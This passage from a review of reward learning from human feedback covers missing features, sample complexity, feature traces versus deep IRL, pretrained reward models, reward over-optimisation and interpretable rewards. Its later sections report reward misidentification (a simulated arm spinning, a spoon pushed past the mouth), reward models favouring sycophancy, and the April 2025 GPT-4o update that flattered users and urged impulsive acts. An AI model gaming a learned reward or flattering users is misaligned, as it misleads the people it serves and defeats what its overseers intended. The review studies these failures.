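Preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data, as scientists often do, may not reveal what the owner wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes both the planner and the reward. The owner who wants to wreck her laptop is about as simple as the one who wants to protect it, because her description needs only two extra minus signs. The owner who acts from habit is among the simplest, because her description contains little beyond the information needed to reproduce her behaviour, which every correct description must contain. A realistic description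 must also specify how strong each of her biases is. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that this makes it longer. Their results also assume a reasonable programming language, since in a contrived one the true description could be the shortest.

A learner cannot tell from behaviour alone whether a feature is missing. If a robot's owner keeps taking a path that the robot's features cannot explain, she may care about something those features leave out, or she may have a systematic bias. The Boltzmann model rules out bias because it treats mistakes as random, and random mistakes would not keep leading her in the same direction. But people do make systematic mistakes, so a robot that relies on this model may search for a feature that doesn't exist.

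Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a machine needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as roughly rational behaviour or which rewards are likely. People must share some of these, since they often agree about when someone is acting irrationally. The detection methods contain such assumptions. Bobu and colleagues assume that people don't waste effort when they push, and Merker and colleagues assume that people attend to a feature when someone asks them to.

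Weaker assumptions may also be enough to tell that a feature is missing. If the robot assumes that the owner's habits don't depend on where her laptop is, it can move the laptop and see whether her detour moves with it. If it assumes that she can usually tell a deliberate choice from a slip, it can ask her whether she meant to take the detour. Both assumptions are plausible for a mug and a laptop, but they are harder to defend for feedback on long answers from a language model, because people may not know what influenced their judgments.

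### Features that nobody planted

In their experiments, Bobu and colleagues chose which feature the robot would lack and told the participants what to correct. Merker and colleagues also chose in advance which feature the demonstrations would neglect. Both groups therefore had a correct answer to check against, but they tested only gaps that a researcher could name and measure.

A more convincing test would use missing features that neither the designer nor the experimenter had chosen. People would use a robot for their own tasks for several weeks and correct it whenever they liked, while the robot recorded its confidence. An interviewer who hadn't seen those records would then show people their corrections and ask for the reasons, and independent judges would decide whether the robot's features could express each reason. Researchers could then calculate the share of missing features that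 the robot detected and the share of other corrections that it wrongly flagged.

The detection rate and the false alarm rate both matter, because corrections about missing features may be rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 corrections concern a missing feature, and the robot flags 80% of these and 10% of the rest. It raises 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so only about 30% of its requests for a new feature are justified. Some people will also be unable to say why they pushed the arm. Researchers could then ask them for feature traces and check whether the new feature helps predict their later corrections.

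## How much human input does each approach need?

Every extra feature on a learner's list has a weight to find, so a longer list requires more feedback. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) calculate the cost for comparisons in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features and that people choose according to the Boltzmann model. After n comparisons, with probability at least 1 − δ,

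error ≤ C × √((d + log(1/δ)) / n)

Here C is a constant, and the error is the typical (root-mean-square) mistake in the reward differences between the pairs that the person compared. To halve this limit, the person has to answer four times as many questions.

In the feature-trace experiments of Bobu and colleagues, the robot arm's raw state had 27 position coordinates. If the log term is ignored, going from 3 features to 27 takes nine times as many comparisons for the same error. With δ = 0.05, the log term is about 3, and the ratio falls to (27 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 5. An owner who could teach three weights with 20 comparisons would need between 100 and 180 to teach 27.

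Even this bound understates how much human input a learner needs when it starts from raw coordinates, because it covers only the weights. A weighted sum of coordinates can favour moving left or up, but not staying away from a laptop in every direction. The learner therefore has to work out what distance is as well as how much it matters.

In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Zhan and colleagues measure complexity with the bracketing number, which also applies to neural networks. Each possible reward function predicts how likely a person is to choose one path over another. A bracket is a pair of functions, at most ε apart, that bound these predictions from below and above. The bracketing number is the smallest number of brackets needed to cover the predictions of every reward function the learner could pick. The logarithm of this number replaces d.

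For a weighted sum, this gives much the same answer as before. If ten values per weight are precise enough, 3 weights have 10³ combinations and 27 weights have 10²⁷. The logarithms are 6.9 and 62.2, again a ratio of nine. The deep IRL network that Bobu and colleagues trained had about 20,000 parameters, so the same count gives 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ combinations. That greatly exaggerates the difficulty, because many settings of a network predict almost the same choices and can share a bracket. The theory gives good reason to expect that learning from raw input requires more human feedback, but no usable estimate of how much more.

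### When more comparisons don't help

Suppose path A has a reward of 1, and paths B and C have rewards of 0. The owner compares A with B a thousand times, but A with C only once. With β = 1, there is a 27% chance that she picks C over A. If she does, the reward function that best fits her answers ranks C above A, and a robot that maximises it takes path C. The average loss is about 0.27, and another thousand comparisons of A with B would not reduce it.

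Zhu and colleagues prove that this can happen however many comparisons there are, with an average loss of at least 0.1 even when the data cover the best behaviour well. Their remedy is to make the robot pessimistic, so that it marks down options that appear rarely in the data. Path C would then get a low score after a single comparison, and the robot would take path A. With this change, the loss shrinks at the same rate as the error in the formula above.

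Good data coverage is harder to get when people judge whole trajectories. The concentrability coefficient measures how well the data cover the optimal policy (*Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). According to *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Zhan and colleagues showed that learning from a fixed set of preferences requires data that cover whole trajectories. When the data include the reward for each step, they only need to cover the individual steps.

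The best option at each point can be common in recorded paths even when the best complete path is rare. Suppose a path has ten choices between left and right, and the recorded paths make each choice at random. On average, the best option at each point appears in half of the recorded paths, but only one path in 1,024 takes the best option all ten times. A short list of features reduces this problem because two paths with the same feature totals have the same reward, so feedback on one also applies to the other.

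### Feature traces against deep IRL

Bobu and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of the first two views by testing FERL, in which people teach features through traces, against deep IRL on the same arm with the same 27 coordinates. In the main tests, people who knew the algorithm supplied the data for both methods. For deep IRL, they recorded demonstrations with varied starts and goals. Some demonstrations focused on a single feature and others on a combination of features.

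In one set of tests, the robot had two features and lacked a third, which was closeness to a laptop, height above the table, or closeness to a person in the three tasks. The true reward gave equal weight to the missing feature and one known feature, and no weight to the other known feature, the tilt of the cup, so both methods also had to learn to ignore the tilt. The deep IRL network received the known features along with the coordinates. Each method had up to ten traces or demonstrations, but deep IRL had more data points because a demonstration averaged 61 states and a trace 31.

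Bobu and colleagues compared the learned rewards with the true one at 10,000 states and averaged the results over ten random seeds. FERL was closer to the true reward at every amount of data. Its error fell steadily as the number of traces grew, while deep IRL's showed no such trend. Deep IRL's results also varied a lot with the particular demonstrations it received, which suggests that it was overfitting. The researchers accept that far more demonstrations might solve this. In a further test with 100 pairs of start and goal positions, FERL's reward also produced paths that scored better on the true reward.

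Other tests started from an empty list of features. The counts of recorded states below are the number of demonstrations or traces multiplied by their average length, which was 64 states for a demonstration and 31 for a trace.

| Features in the true reward | FERL | Deep IRL | States, FERL | States, deep IRL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Height above the table | 10 traces, 1 demonstration | 10 demonstrations | 374 | 640 |
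| Height and laptop | 20 traces, 2 demonstrations | 20 demonstrations | 748 | 1,280 |
| Height, laptop and person | 30 traces, 3 demonstrations | 30 demonstrations | 1,122 | 1,920 |

FERL's rewards were again closer to the true ones overall. With height alone, deep IRL also learned a good reward once it had enough demonstrations, and the two methods produced equally good paths. With two or three features, FERL's paths were better. The difference in path quality was not significant across all three tasks, but it was significant (p = 0.0097) when the researchers excluded the height task. They ran this second analysis because the first had found no significant difference, so the result is weaker evidence than a p-value of 0.0097 would normally be.

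The results also depended on who taught the features. Bobu and colleagues repeated both sets of tests with the features from their study of 12 novices. With one feature missing, FERL still clearly beat deep IRL. When FERL had to build the whole reward from novices' features, it no longer had a significant advantage. The comparison put FERL at a disadvantage, because deep IRL still used expert demonstrations from the real arm.

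The tests also suited FERL because the true reward was always a weighted sum of features that traces can teach, which is the form FERL assumes. An owner who minds the laptop only when the mug is full has a preference that doesn't fit this form, so FERL would need a feature that combines the two. FERL's developers also ran the comparison, and the deep IRL network was small and trained only on these demonstrations. The results are therefore weak evidence of how feature traces compare with current reward models, which start from pretrained networks.

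### Adding a sentence to each demonstration

Some of the information in a demonstration is easy to put into words, so Hwang and colleagues measured how many fewer demonstrations are needed when a person also gives an instruction. Their method, Masked IRL, penalises a reward network for using parts of the state that a mask marks as irrelevant to the instruction. They simulated people who liked, disliked or ignored each of five features, which gives 242 possible preferences (3⁵ − 1, leaving out the person who ignores all five). They trained one network on 40 of these preferences, fine-tuned it on 30 others, and tested how often it picked the better of two unfamiliar paths.

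Masked IRL did well with five demonstrations per preference. A network that received the same instructions without the penalty needed 4.7 times as much data on average to match it, though the paper's abstract gives 4.7 as the maximum. The simpler alternative of setting the irrelevant numbers to zero needed up to 33% more data than Masked IRL.

When many preferences share a network, each preference needs five demonstrations, or 200 for the 40 training preferences. A program generated these in simulation, but on a real arm two experts recorded 1,200 demonstrations for 50 preferences, or 24 per preference. The learned rewards were then used to choose paths for preferences outside the training data. The gap in reward between the chosen path and the best available one was 44.8% smaller for Masked IRL with GPT-4o's masks than for the network trained without a penalty, and 59.4% smaller with perfect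 masks.

Hwang and colleagues did not compare Masked IRL with FERL, so the 4.7-fold saving doesn't show whether an owner's time is better spent providing a sentence or a set of feature traces.

### What pretraining saves

Liang and colleagues moved most of the human work to an earlier stage by training ROBOMETER, their reward model for robot videos, on more than a million trajectories. In one experiment, a robot practised a task using only ROBOMETER's scores, and its success rate rose from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes, while people only had to reset the scene.

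ROBOMETER was much less accurate on RoboFAC, a dataset of robot failures and corrections, until the researchers fine-tuned it on 11,000 trajectories from that dataset. They used Kendall's τ to measure how well its scores ranked attempts at the same task. τ is 1 if every pair is in the right order, 0 at chance and −1 if every pair is reversed. The last column converts τ into the share of pairs in the right order, assuming no ties.

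| Model | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the right order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ROBOMETER without fine-tuning | 0.44 | 72% |
| Qwen3-VL, fine-tuned | 0.10 | 55% |
| ROBOMETER, fine-tuned | 0.80 | 90% |

ROBOMETER was built from Qwen3-VL, a general model of images and text. Qwen3-VL's poor result shows that general pretraining was not enough here, even with 11,000 relevant examples. The million robot trajectories made those examples far more useful.

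The kind of data also mattered. In a simulated benchmark, Liang and colleagues trained a version of the model on 1,709 successful demonstrations to predict progress, and it reached a τ of 0.63 on new tasks. Building comparisons out of the same demonstrations raised this to 0.74, and adding 1,929 failed attempts raised it to 0.92. A learner that sees only successes can predict their progress fairly well by assuming that it always rises, but that assumption doesn't help it recognise failures.

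A large dataset did not make up for a lack of pretraining. Liang and colleagues also trained a 500-million-parameter network, without the pretrained backbone, on the full set of more than a million trajectories. Its τ on recordings from unfamiliar scenes was 0.01, compared with 0.64 for ROBOMETER. The two networks also differ in design, so pretraining may not account for the whole gap.

Text shows a similar pattern, since the 70-comparison rubric of Xie and colleagues also relied on what Qwen3-8B had already learned.

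A robot's owner cannot record 11,000 trajectories herself, so she needs to know how much a pretrained model could learn from a few dozen. Liang and colleagues warn that ROBOMETER may miss failures that are rare or specific to one task. It may likewise miss preferences that few people share.

### Counting minutes

Numbers of demonstrations, traces and answers are not directly comparable. Hwang and colleagues point out that a comparison carries at most one bit of information, and that learning a single reward from comparisons often takes thousands of them. A demonstration can carry up to 10 bits if the owner is choosing among 1,000 equally likely paths. But performing the task takes longer than picking an option. For language models, Zeng and colleagues report that demonstrations typically cost more to collect than preferences.

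Someone who ranks four answers reads each one only once but settles the order of six pairs. OpenAI treated these pairs as separate comparisons when it trained InstructGPT, an early language model that learned from human rankings. Zhu and colleagues prove that fitting the reward to the ranking as a whole makes better use of the same data. Experiments by Merker and colleagues show that choosing questions well also reduces the number of questions a person has to answer.

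Bobu and colleagues matched the human input for FERL and deep IRL by the number of recorded states, but comparing the methods by time could give a different result. Suppose a feature trace takes 15 seconds and a demonstration takes 30. For the reward with three features, FERL's 30 traces and 3 demonstrations would take 9 minutes, and deep IRL's 30 demonstrations would take 15. However, the novices first had a ten-minute introduction to feature traces. If people can give demonstrations without an introduction, FERL would take 19 minutes in total, longer than deep IRL. FERL would make up the difference if the user later wanted a different reward based on the same features. She would need to give only three new demonstrations, which would take 90 seconds, while deep IRL would start over and take another 15 minutes.

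Pretraining similarly spreads out the human time it needs, but over many people. If a dataset takes a million minutes to record and 100,000 owners use the resulting model, each owner's share is ten minutes. An owner doesn't spend those minutes herself, which is a large practical advantage. However, the people who recorded the dataset were recording other tasks and may have had no laptop to protect.

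Human input also includes the designer's time. FERL needed a raw state that the researchers had reduced by hand. FERL and Masked IRL also received the exact positions of the objects, which a vision system would have to supply in a home. ROBOMETER works from video and does not need a list of object positions.

Under the third view, an obedient robot needs no training before its first order, but its owner has to keep giving orders for as long as she uses it. An imitator needs demonstrations, and Ross and Bagnell's error bound grows with the square of the task's length, which suggests that long tasks need many demonstrations. Zeng and colleagues describe a recent result in which the guarantee does not get worse as tasks get longer if training finds the exact minimum of the usual imitation loss. Neural network training generally stops short of that minimum, and they know of no study of how much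 this matters.

### An experiment with equal time

A fair test would give each method the same amount of human time, including lessons, resets and failed attempts. It would also include a pretrained reward model that works from camera images, which the comparison between FERL and deep IRL lacked. Participants would decide for themselves how a real robot arm should carry things around a cluttered table. They would not tell the experimenters their preferences, so nobody could prepare a suitable feature or a convenient set of coordinates in advance.

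Each participant would teach the same preference in two ways, in random order. For example, she might spend 30 minutes on feature traces and a few demonstrations, and another 30 on demonstrations and comparisons to fine-tune the pretrained model. Other participants would use written instructions or plain imitation, and some would have only 10 minutes per method. The experimenters would have no formula for the true reward, so participants would judge the results. The experimenters would move the objects to new places, and each participant would choose between the paths from her two robots without knowing which was which.

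If people preferred one method 60% of the time, an experiment would need about 200 independent choices to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Choices by the same person are not independent, so the experiment would need far more than the 12 participants who taught features in the study by Bobu and colleagues. Asking some participants in the new experiment to teach a second preference would show how much of their first effort carried over.

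The best method may depend on how common the preference is. A pretrained model may need only a minute or two to learn to avoid a laptop, but it could need as long as any other network to learn about wet varnish. Independent raters should therefore sort the preferences into common and unusual ones before anyone analyses the results.

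## Does the learned reward hold in new situations?

A learned reward can do well in new situations that resemble its training data and still fail in the situations that the robot seeks out. Suppose the coffee robot has learned its reward from its owner's comparisons of paths, and she now wants her mug on a different shelf. Most paths to that shelf resemble paths she has already compared. If the reward also predicts comparisons that were held out of training, it will probably rank most of the new paths correctly. But the robot looks for the path with the highest learned reward, and that reward may be high only because of an error.

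### Accurate predictions and bad behaviour

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) measured this gap in three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must bring its fingertip to a target. In the other two, a robot arm feeds a person with a spoon or scratches an itch on the person's arm. An expert controller that took random actions anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time produced 324 recordings. A program with access to the true reward compared every pair of recordings, which gave 52,326 comparisons.

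The reward network received every input the true reward depended on, along with irrelevant ones. In Reacher, the true reward depended on five numbers, which described the gap between fingertip and target and the force at each joint. The network also received eight irrelevant numbers, including the joint angles and speeds. The researchers then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true one.

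| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reacher | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In every task, the learned reward scored the worse behaviour higher than the better one, so poor training of the robots does not explain the failures.

The Reacher arm folded up and spun because the reward network had given joint speed a small positive weight. In the recordings, faster joints went with a slightly higher true reward. The weight hardly affected the network's predictions on the recordings, because the arm never spun that fast in them. This kind of mistake is called causal confusion: the learner relies on something that accompanies the reward in the training data but doesn't cause it. When the researchers removed irrelevant inputs, performance improved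 almost in proportion to the number removed.

The feeding robot's network learned the wrong reward for an input that did matter, the spoon's position. Nearly all the recordings showed the spoon in front of the person's face, so the network learned to reward movement towards the back of the head. Let x be the spoon's position in centimetres, with the mouth at 0 and positions behind it negative. A reward of −x matches the correct reward of −|x| everywhere in front of the face. At 10 cm behind the mouth, the correct reward is −10 but the learned one is +10, so the robot moved the spoon past the mouth.

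In a separate test of the feeding task, Tien and colleagues hid all information about the food from the reward network. The robot's success rate fell from 97% to 4% because it brought the spoon to the mouth without keeping the food on it. A robot trained on the true reward with the same limited view still succeeded 99% of the time, so the task was still possible, but the network could not learn the reward without the missing information.

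These networks were small and trained from scratch. More data sometimes helped. Success at feeding rose from 6% with 780 comparisons to 60% with the full set, though success at scratching barely improved. In a running task where the true reward depended almost entirely on forward speed, the larger datasets produced a roughly correct reward.

A robot can learn the wrong behaviour even from a correct reward. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always on the right. An agent can learn to run to the right instead of going for the coin.

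### Length, style and agreement

Reward models for language models are much larger and start from pretrained networks, but they also learn to reward features that merely accompany good answers. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write pairs of answers that differed mainly in one of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness or sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The rankings of four reward models differed from the majority judgment 39.4% of the time on average, and more than half the time for jargon and vagueness.

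The training data may explain part of this. When only one of two answers contained jargon, annotators chose the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models can amplify such slight preferences into strong ones.

To repair the models, the researchers took pairs in which neither answer had a given flaw and had GPT-4o add the flaw to the rejected answer. They then trained the reward models to score the chosen answer above this new version. Average disagreement with people fell to 32.5%, but the effect varied by feature:

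| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (points) |
| --- | --- |
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| List formatting | +4.7 |

Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the two increases to overcorrection. The original models already favoured lists about as often as people did, and they favoured sycophantic answers less often than people did.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found overcorrection in leading reward models too. On school maths problems, an older model favoured long answers. Developers of several newer models had curated the training data to remove this bias, but those models sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a long correct one.

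Their repair changes the reward model's internal representation of an answer, a list of numbers h. They average h over long correct answers, subtract the average for short correct answers, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that stands for length, and they remove it from every answer:

new h = h − (p · h) × p

For example, if p = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (5, 5), then p · h = 7 and the new h is (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along p. The repair reduced the length bias and lowered average accuracy on RewardBench2 only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the reward models chose among 64 answers to each maths problem, their accuracy rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

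The same approach did not work for sycophancy. Fein and colleagues used only questions on which a reward model favoured the right answer when the user expressed no opinion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the five models favoured it between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing a direction for agreement could not reduce this error without side effects, such as making the models agree less with users who were right.

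Other training methods may do better. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes a reward model whose scores hardly change with response length. Sycophantic phrasing lowered its average accuracy by 1.7 points on familiar data and 1.1 points on unfamiliar data. But *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that repairing one bias can redirect optimisation towards another. A language model that can no longer earn reward by writing more might earn it by agreeing more or sounding more confident.

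### Measuring over-optimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a developer can optimise a learned reward before the results get worse. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on these labels. They then optimised a language model's answers against one of the smaller reward models and scored the results with the gold model.

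The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n, in which the language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks one. The KL divergence from the original language model is then log n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold reward followed these formulas:

best-of-n: gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × log d)

The constants α and β depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of training data. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gain from best-of-n peaks at 1 when n is about 150 and falls to 0.66 by n = 60,000, although the small model's own score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed it with an experiment up to n = 60,000.

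Larger reward models and more comparisons led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. A KL penalty during reinforcement learning had the same effect as stopping early, and it did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the original model. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

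Over-optimisation also occurs in methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits results from these methods when GPT-4 judges the outputs. Correcting for length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

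Gao and colleagues could not find a clear rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, M comparisons and a KL limit of K allow an average gain in true reward of at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the spread of true rewards among answers and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If σ is 1, p is 1% and K is large, 600 comparisons allow a gain of up to 2.3, and 300,000 allow up to 4.2. Five hundred times as much data doesn't even double the limit. Aouad and colleagues recommend a K of roughly log(pM), or about 8 nats for the larger dataset. A smaller K leaves some of the possible gain unused, and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

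In tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the highest gold reward grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. This formula explained 95% to 99% of the variation. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted about as well, so the exact formula is uncertain, but the gains from extra data clearly shrink.

The experiment probably makes optimisation look safer than it is, because the researchers used the gold reward to find the best stopping point, and developers don't have a gold reward. Aouad and colleagues did not test human labels or train a language model on the rewards. Their theory also treats the rewards of different answers as independent, so that feedback on one answer carries no information about another, which isn't true of a reward built on a short list of features. The gold and small models read the same text, so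 neither set of experiments covers the case where the learner's input lacks something people care about.

### Why a low average error is not enough

*The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* includes the question of which learning methods are certain to produce a good enough reward. It lists a paper by Fluri and colleagues, *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions: Low Training Error Does Not Guarantee Low Regret*. Regret is the reward a machine loses by not choosing the best available behaviour.

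As with the railway switches of Cross and colleagues, a single error in the learned reward can lead to a bad choice. Suppose one of 1,000 training paths crosses the wet varnish. The learned reward gives this path 1 when its true reward is 0, and is correct about all the others, the best of which has a reward of 0.9. The average error is only 0.001, but the robot picks the path across the varnish and gets a true reward of 0 instead of 0.9.

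If a path makes up a share s of the training data, an error of e in its reward adds only s × e to the average error. When the average error is ε and every path has a share of at least s, the robot can lose at most ε / s. In the example, this limit is 1, and the average error would have to be below 0.0001 to guarantee a loss below 0.1. For a robot arm, most possible paths never appear in the data, so s is 0 and the average error puts no limit on the loss.

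Better coverage does not help if the learner has the wrong model of what people are judging. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider people who choose between steps partly by what they expect to happen later. In their example, a robot moves between three states: a waiting state with a reward of 0, a preparatory state with a reward of −1, and a goal with a large reward, say 20. At each step in the waiting state, the robot has a 1 in 15 chance of reaching the preparatory state. From there it can go to the goal, and then it returns to the waiting state. A full cycle takes 17 steps on average and earns 19, or about 1.1 per step.

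People would rate the preparatory state highly because the goal comes next. The standard method treats these high ratings as immediate reward. With unlimited comparisons, it learns a reward of about 16.8 for the preparatory state and 18.9 for the goal, relative to waiting. A robot that maximises this learned reward stays in the preparatory state because it gets 16.8 per step there, compared with about 2.1 for repeating the cycle. The robot's true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible, even though the learned reward predicts people's choices perfectly.

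Marklund and colleagues proved their result only for this three-state example, but they expect the problem wherever a machine can rarely return to the goal and can easily stay in a state that leads to it. The program that stayed at the top of the ladder in *Montezuma's Revenge* made a similar mistake.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A reward can pass its tests and still produce bad behaviour, as happened with ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

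OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals. An update to GPT-4o added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour more agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It described this as an early assessment and said changes to memory and more recent data may also have contributed. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

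The offline tests generally looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also tried the model with a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial relied partly on the same thumbs ratings as the new signal, so it was not an independent check, and a model that had learned to please users was likely to do well in it. OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy before releases and will let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the trial results look good.

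### How the three views compare

The experiments by Tien and colleagues provide evidence both for and against named features. If the feeding robot had received the spoon's distance from the mouth as a feature, a weighted sum could not have rewarded it for moving behind the head, because equal distances in front and behind would earn equal rewards. In the scratching task, adding an input for whether the robot had successfully scratched greatly improved performance. But a list of features that omitted the food would fail in the same way as the network that could not observe the food.

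A named feature can also get the wrong weight. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) studies rewards built from the items of a written rubric. Such a reward is less able to learn a bias that the rubric does not represent. But sycophancy, which was on the rubric, received a positive weight even though the written principles behind the training preferences discouraged it.

A network trained on raw data can represent spilled food or wet varnish if its input shows them, but it can also reward anything that happens to accompany good behaviour. Pretraining doesn't remove this risk, since the reward models Fein and colleagues tested were all pretrained. The second view therefore depends heavily on how varied the training data are and how hard the machine optimises.

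Imitating demonstrations avoids the search for extreme states. Nothing would train an imitator to spin the Reacher arm if nobody had demonstrated it. But an imitator's errors can compound, and it also suffers from causal confusion. Tien and colleagues cite earlier work in which giving an imitator more information made it perform worse.

Named features offer the best protection against strong optimisation when people can list nearly everything that matters. If the list is less complete, a network that receives the raw data might represent what is missing, but the reward it learns should be optimised less strongly.

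### Breaking the correlations

A test could settle the dispute by separating features known to be correlated and then measuring how the machine behaves after optimisation. Bharadwaj and colleagues separated such features, but they measured the reward models' choices, not the behaviour that would result from optimising against those models. Gao and colleagues measured results after optimisation but did not deliberately separate correlated features.

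Experimenters could give every method the same feedback on a task with several built-in correlations. For example, careful paths might also be slow, and the laptop might always be on the left, next to a wet patch that the cameras can see but the feature list omits. After training, the experimenters would break one correlation at a time by moving the laptop, the wet patch or the goal. They would then optimise each method's learned reward at several strengths and have people judge the resulting paths. The developers of each method would have to choose their preferred strength before seeing the judgements.

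The second view would be supported if a pretrained network avoided the wet patch in its new position and still behaved well under strong optimisation. The first view would be supported if the network instead avoided the left side of the table, while a learner with named features handled the moved laptop correctly. Copying would look better if its paths were still acceptable after the objects moved.

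Experimenters should also record each reward's accuracy on held-out comparisons, to find out whether this easier test predicts behaviour. Accuracy predicted behaviour poorly in the experiments by Tien and colleagues, where some rewards with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%.

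## Can people inspect and correct the learned reward?

If accuracy on held-out comparisons is a poor guide to behaviour, people could instead examine the reward before a machine acts on it. Researchers call a reward interpretable when it has one or more of three properties. A reward is readable if a person can understand a description of it, such as a list that gives laptop distance a weight of 2. The description is faithful if it matches what the program computes, so that the number labelled "laptop distance" depends only on that distance. The reward is correctable if a person can change it and get the effect she expects, such as a wider detour around the laptop after she raises the weight.

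### Named qualities with weights

A weighted sum of a few features is the easiest reward to read. But Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, warn that people may not be able to work out a plan from the weights. The coffee robot's owner can't tell from the weights 0.5, 1 and 2 whether the mug will pass 20 or 40 cm from her laptop, because that also depends on the layout of the table. Long lists of features are even harder to interpret because she has to keep many of them in mind at once.

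Rewards for text can take the same form. *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (Go, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) uses 13 named qualities, such as helpfulness, factuality and readability, plus the answer's length. A language model scores an answer from 1 to 10 on each quality. The method rescales every score to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then fits one weight per score to people's comparisons. This is the Boltzmann model with a linear reward, except that a language model computes most of the features.

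Go and colleagues compared reward models by having each one pick the best of 16 answers. Another language model, Claude 2, then compared the picked answer with a random one from the same 16. The table shows how often the picked answer won on a dataset of conversations with an assistant (HH-RLHF) and one of replies to questions posted online (SHP).

| Reward model | HH-RLHF | SHP |
| --- | --- | --- |
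| Named qualities, scored by GPT-3.5 | 81% | 67% |
| Named qualities, scored by Flan-T5 | 74% | 58% |
| Opaque model built from Flan-T5 | 59% | 56% |
| Opaque models trained on larger datasets | 83% | 62% |

The readable rewards were at least as accurate as an opaque model built from the same network, and on HH-RLHF they did much better. Most of that gain did not come from splitting the judgement into parts, since the win rate was already 71% when Flan-T5 scored only helpfulness. It was 75% with six features and 74% with all 14, but each of these figures has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so the further gains may be due to chance. An opaque model with more training data also closed the gap on HH-RLHF. Go and colleagues acknowledge that they used Claude 2 in place of human judges.

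The reward built from named qualities was less prone to over-optimisation than the opaque model. Go and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' test, with a gold reward model in place of people and up to 256 answers to choose from. On SHP, the rank correlation between the learned and gold rewards as the number of answers grew was 0.93 for the qualities scored by Flan-T5 and 0.06 for the opaque model. With only 14 weights, the reward built from named qualities has little capacity to fit chance patterns in the data.

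### Rewards in the form of a tree

A decision tree can express preferences that a weighted sum cannot, such as minding the laptop only when the mug is full, because it can ask about the mug first. Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, train such trees on comparisons, starting from the raw state x. In the simplest version, each branching point computes the probability of going left as

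P(left) = σ(w · x + b)

where w and b are learned. Every branch ends in a reward. The soft version of the tree averages these rewards, weighted by the probability of reaching each one, and the hard version returns the reward at the most probable end. If a state has a 60% chance of reaching a reward of 1 and a 40% chance of reaching 0, the soft reward is 0.6 and the hard reward is 1. Only the hard version lets a person trace a reward to a few left-or-right decisions.

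Kalra and Brown then trained agents on the learned rewards. The numbers for the three games in the table are averages over the middle half of the results. The numbers for the grids, where an agent collects images of handwritten digits, are percentages of the best possible return. Each tree entry is for the best variant Kalra and Brown tried.

| Task | Soft tree | Hard tree | Neural network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
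| CartPole (maximum 200) | 200 | 200 | 180 |
| Grid with digits 0 to 3 | 98% | 95% | 99.5% |
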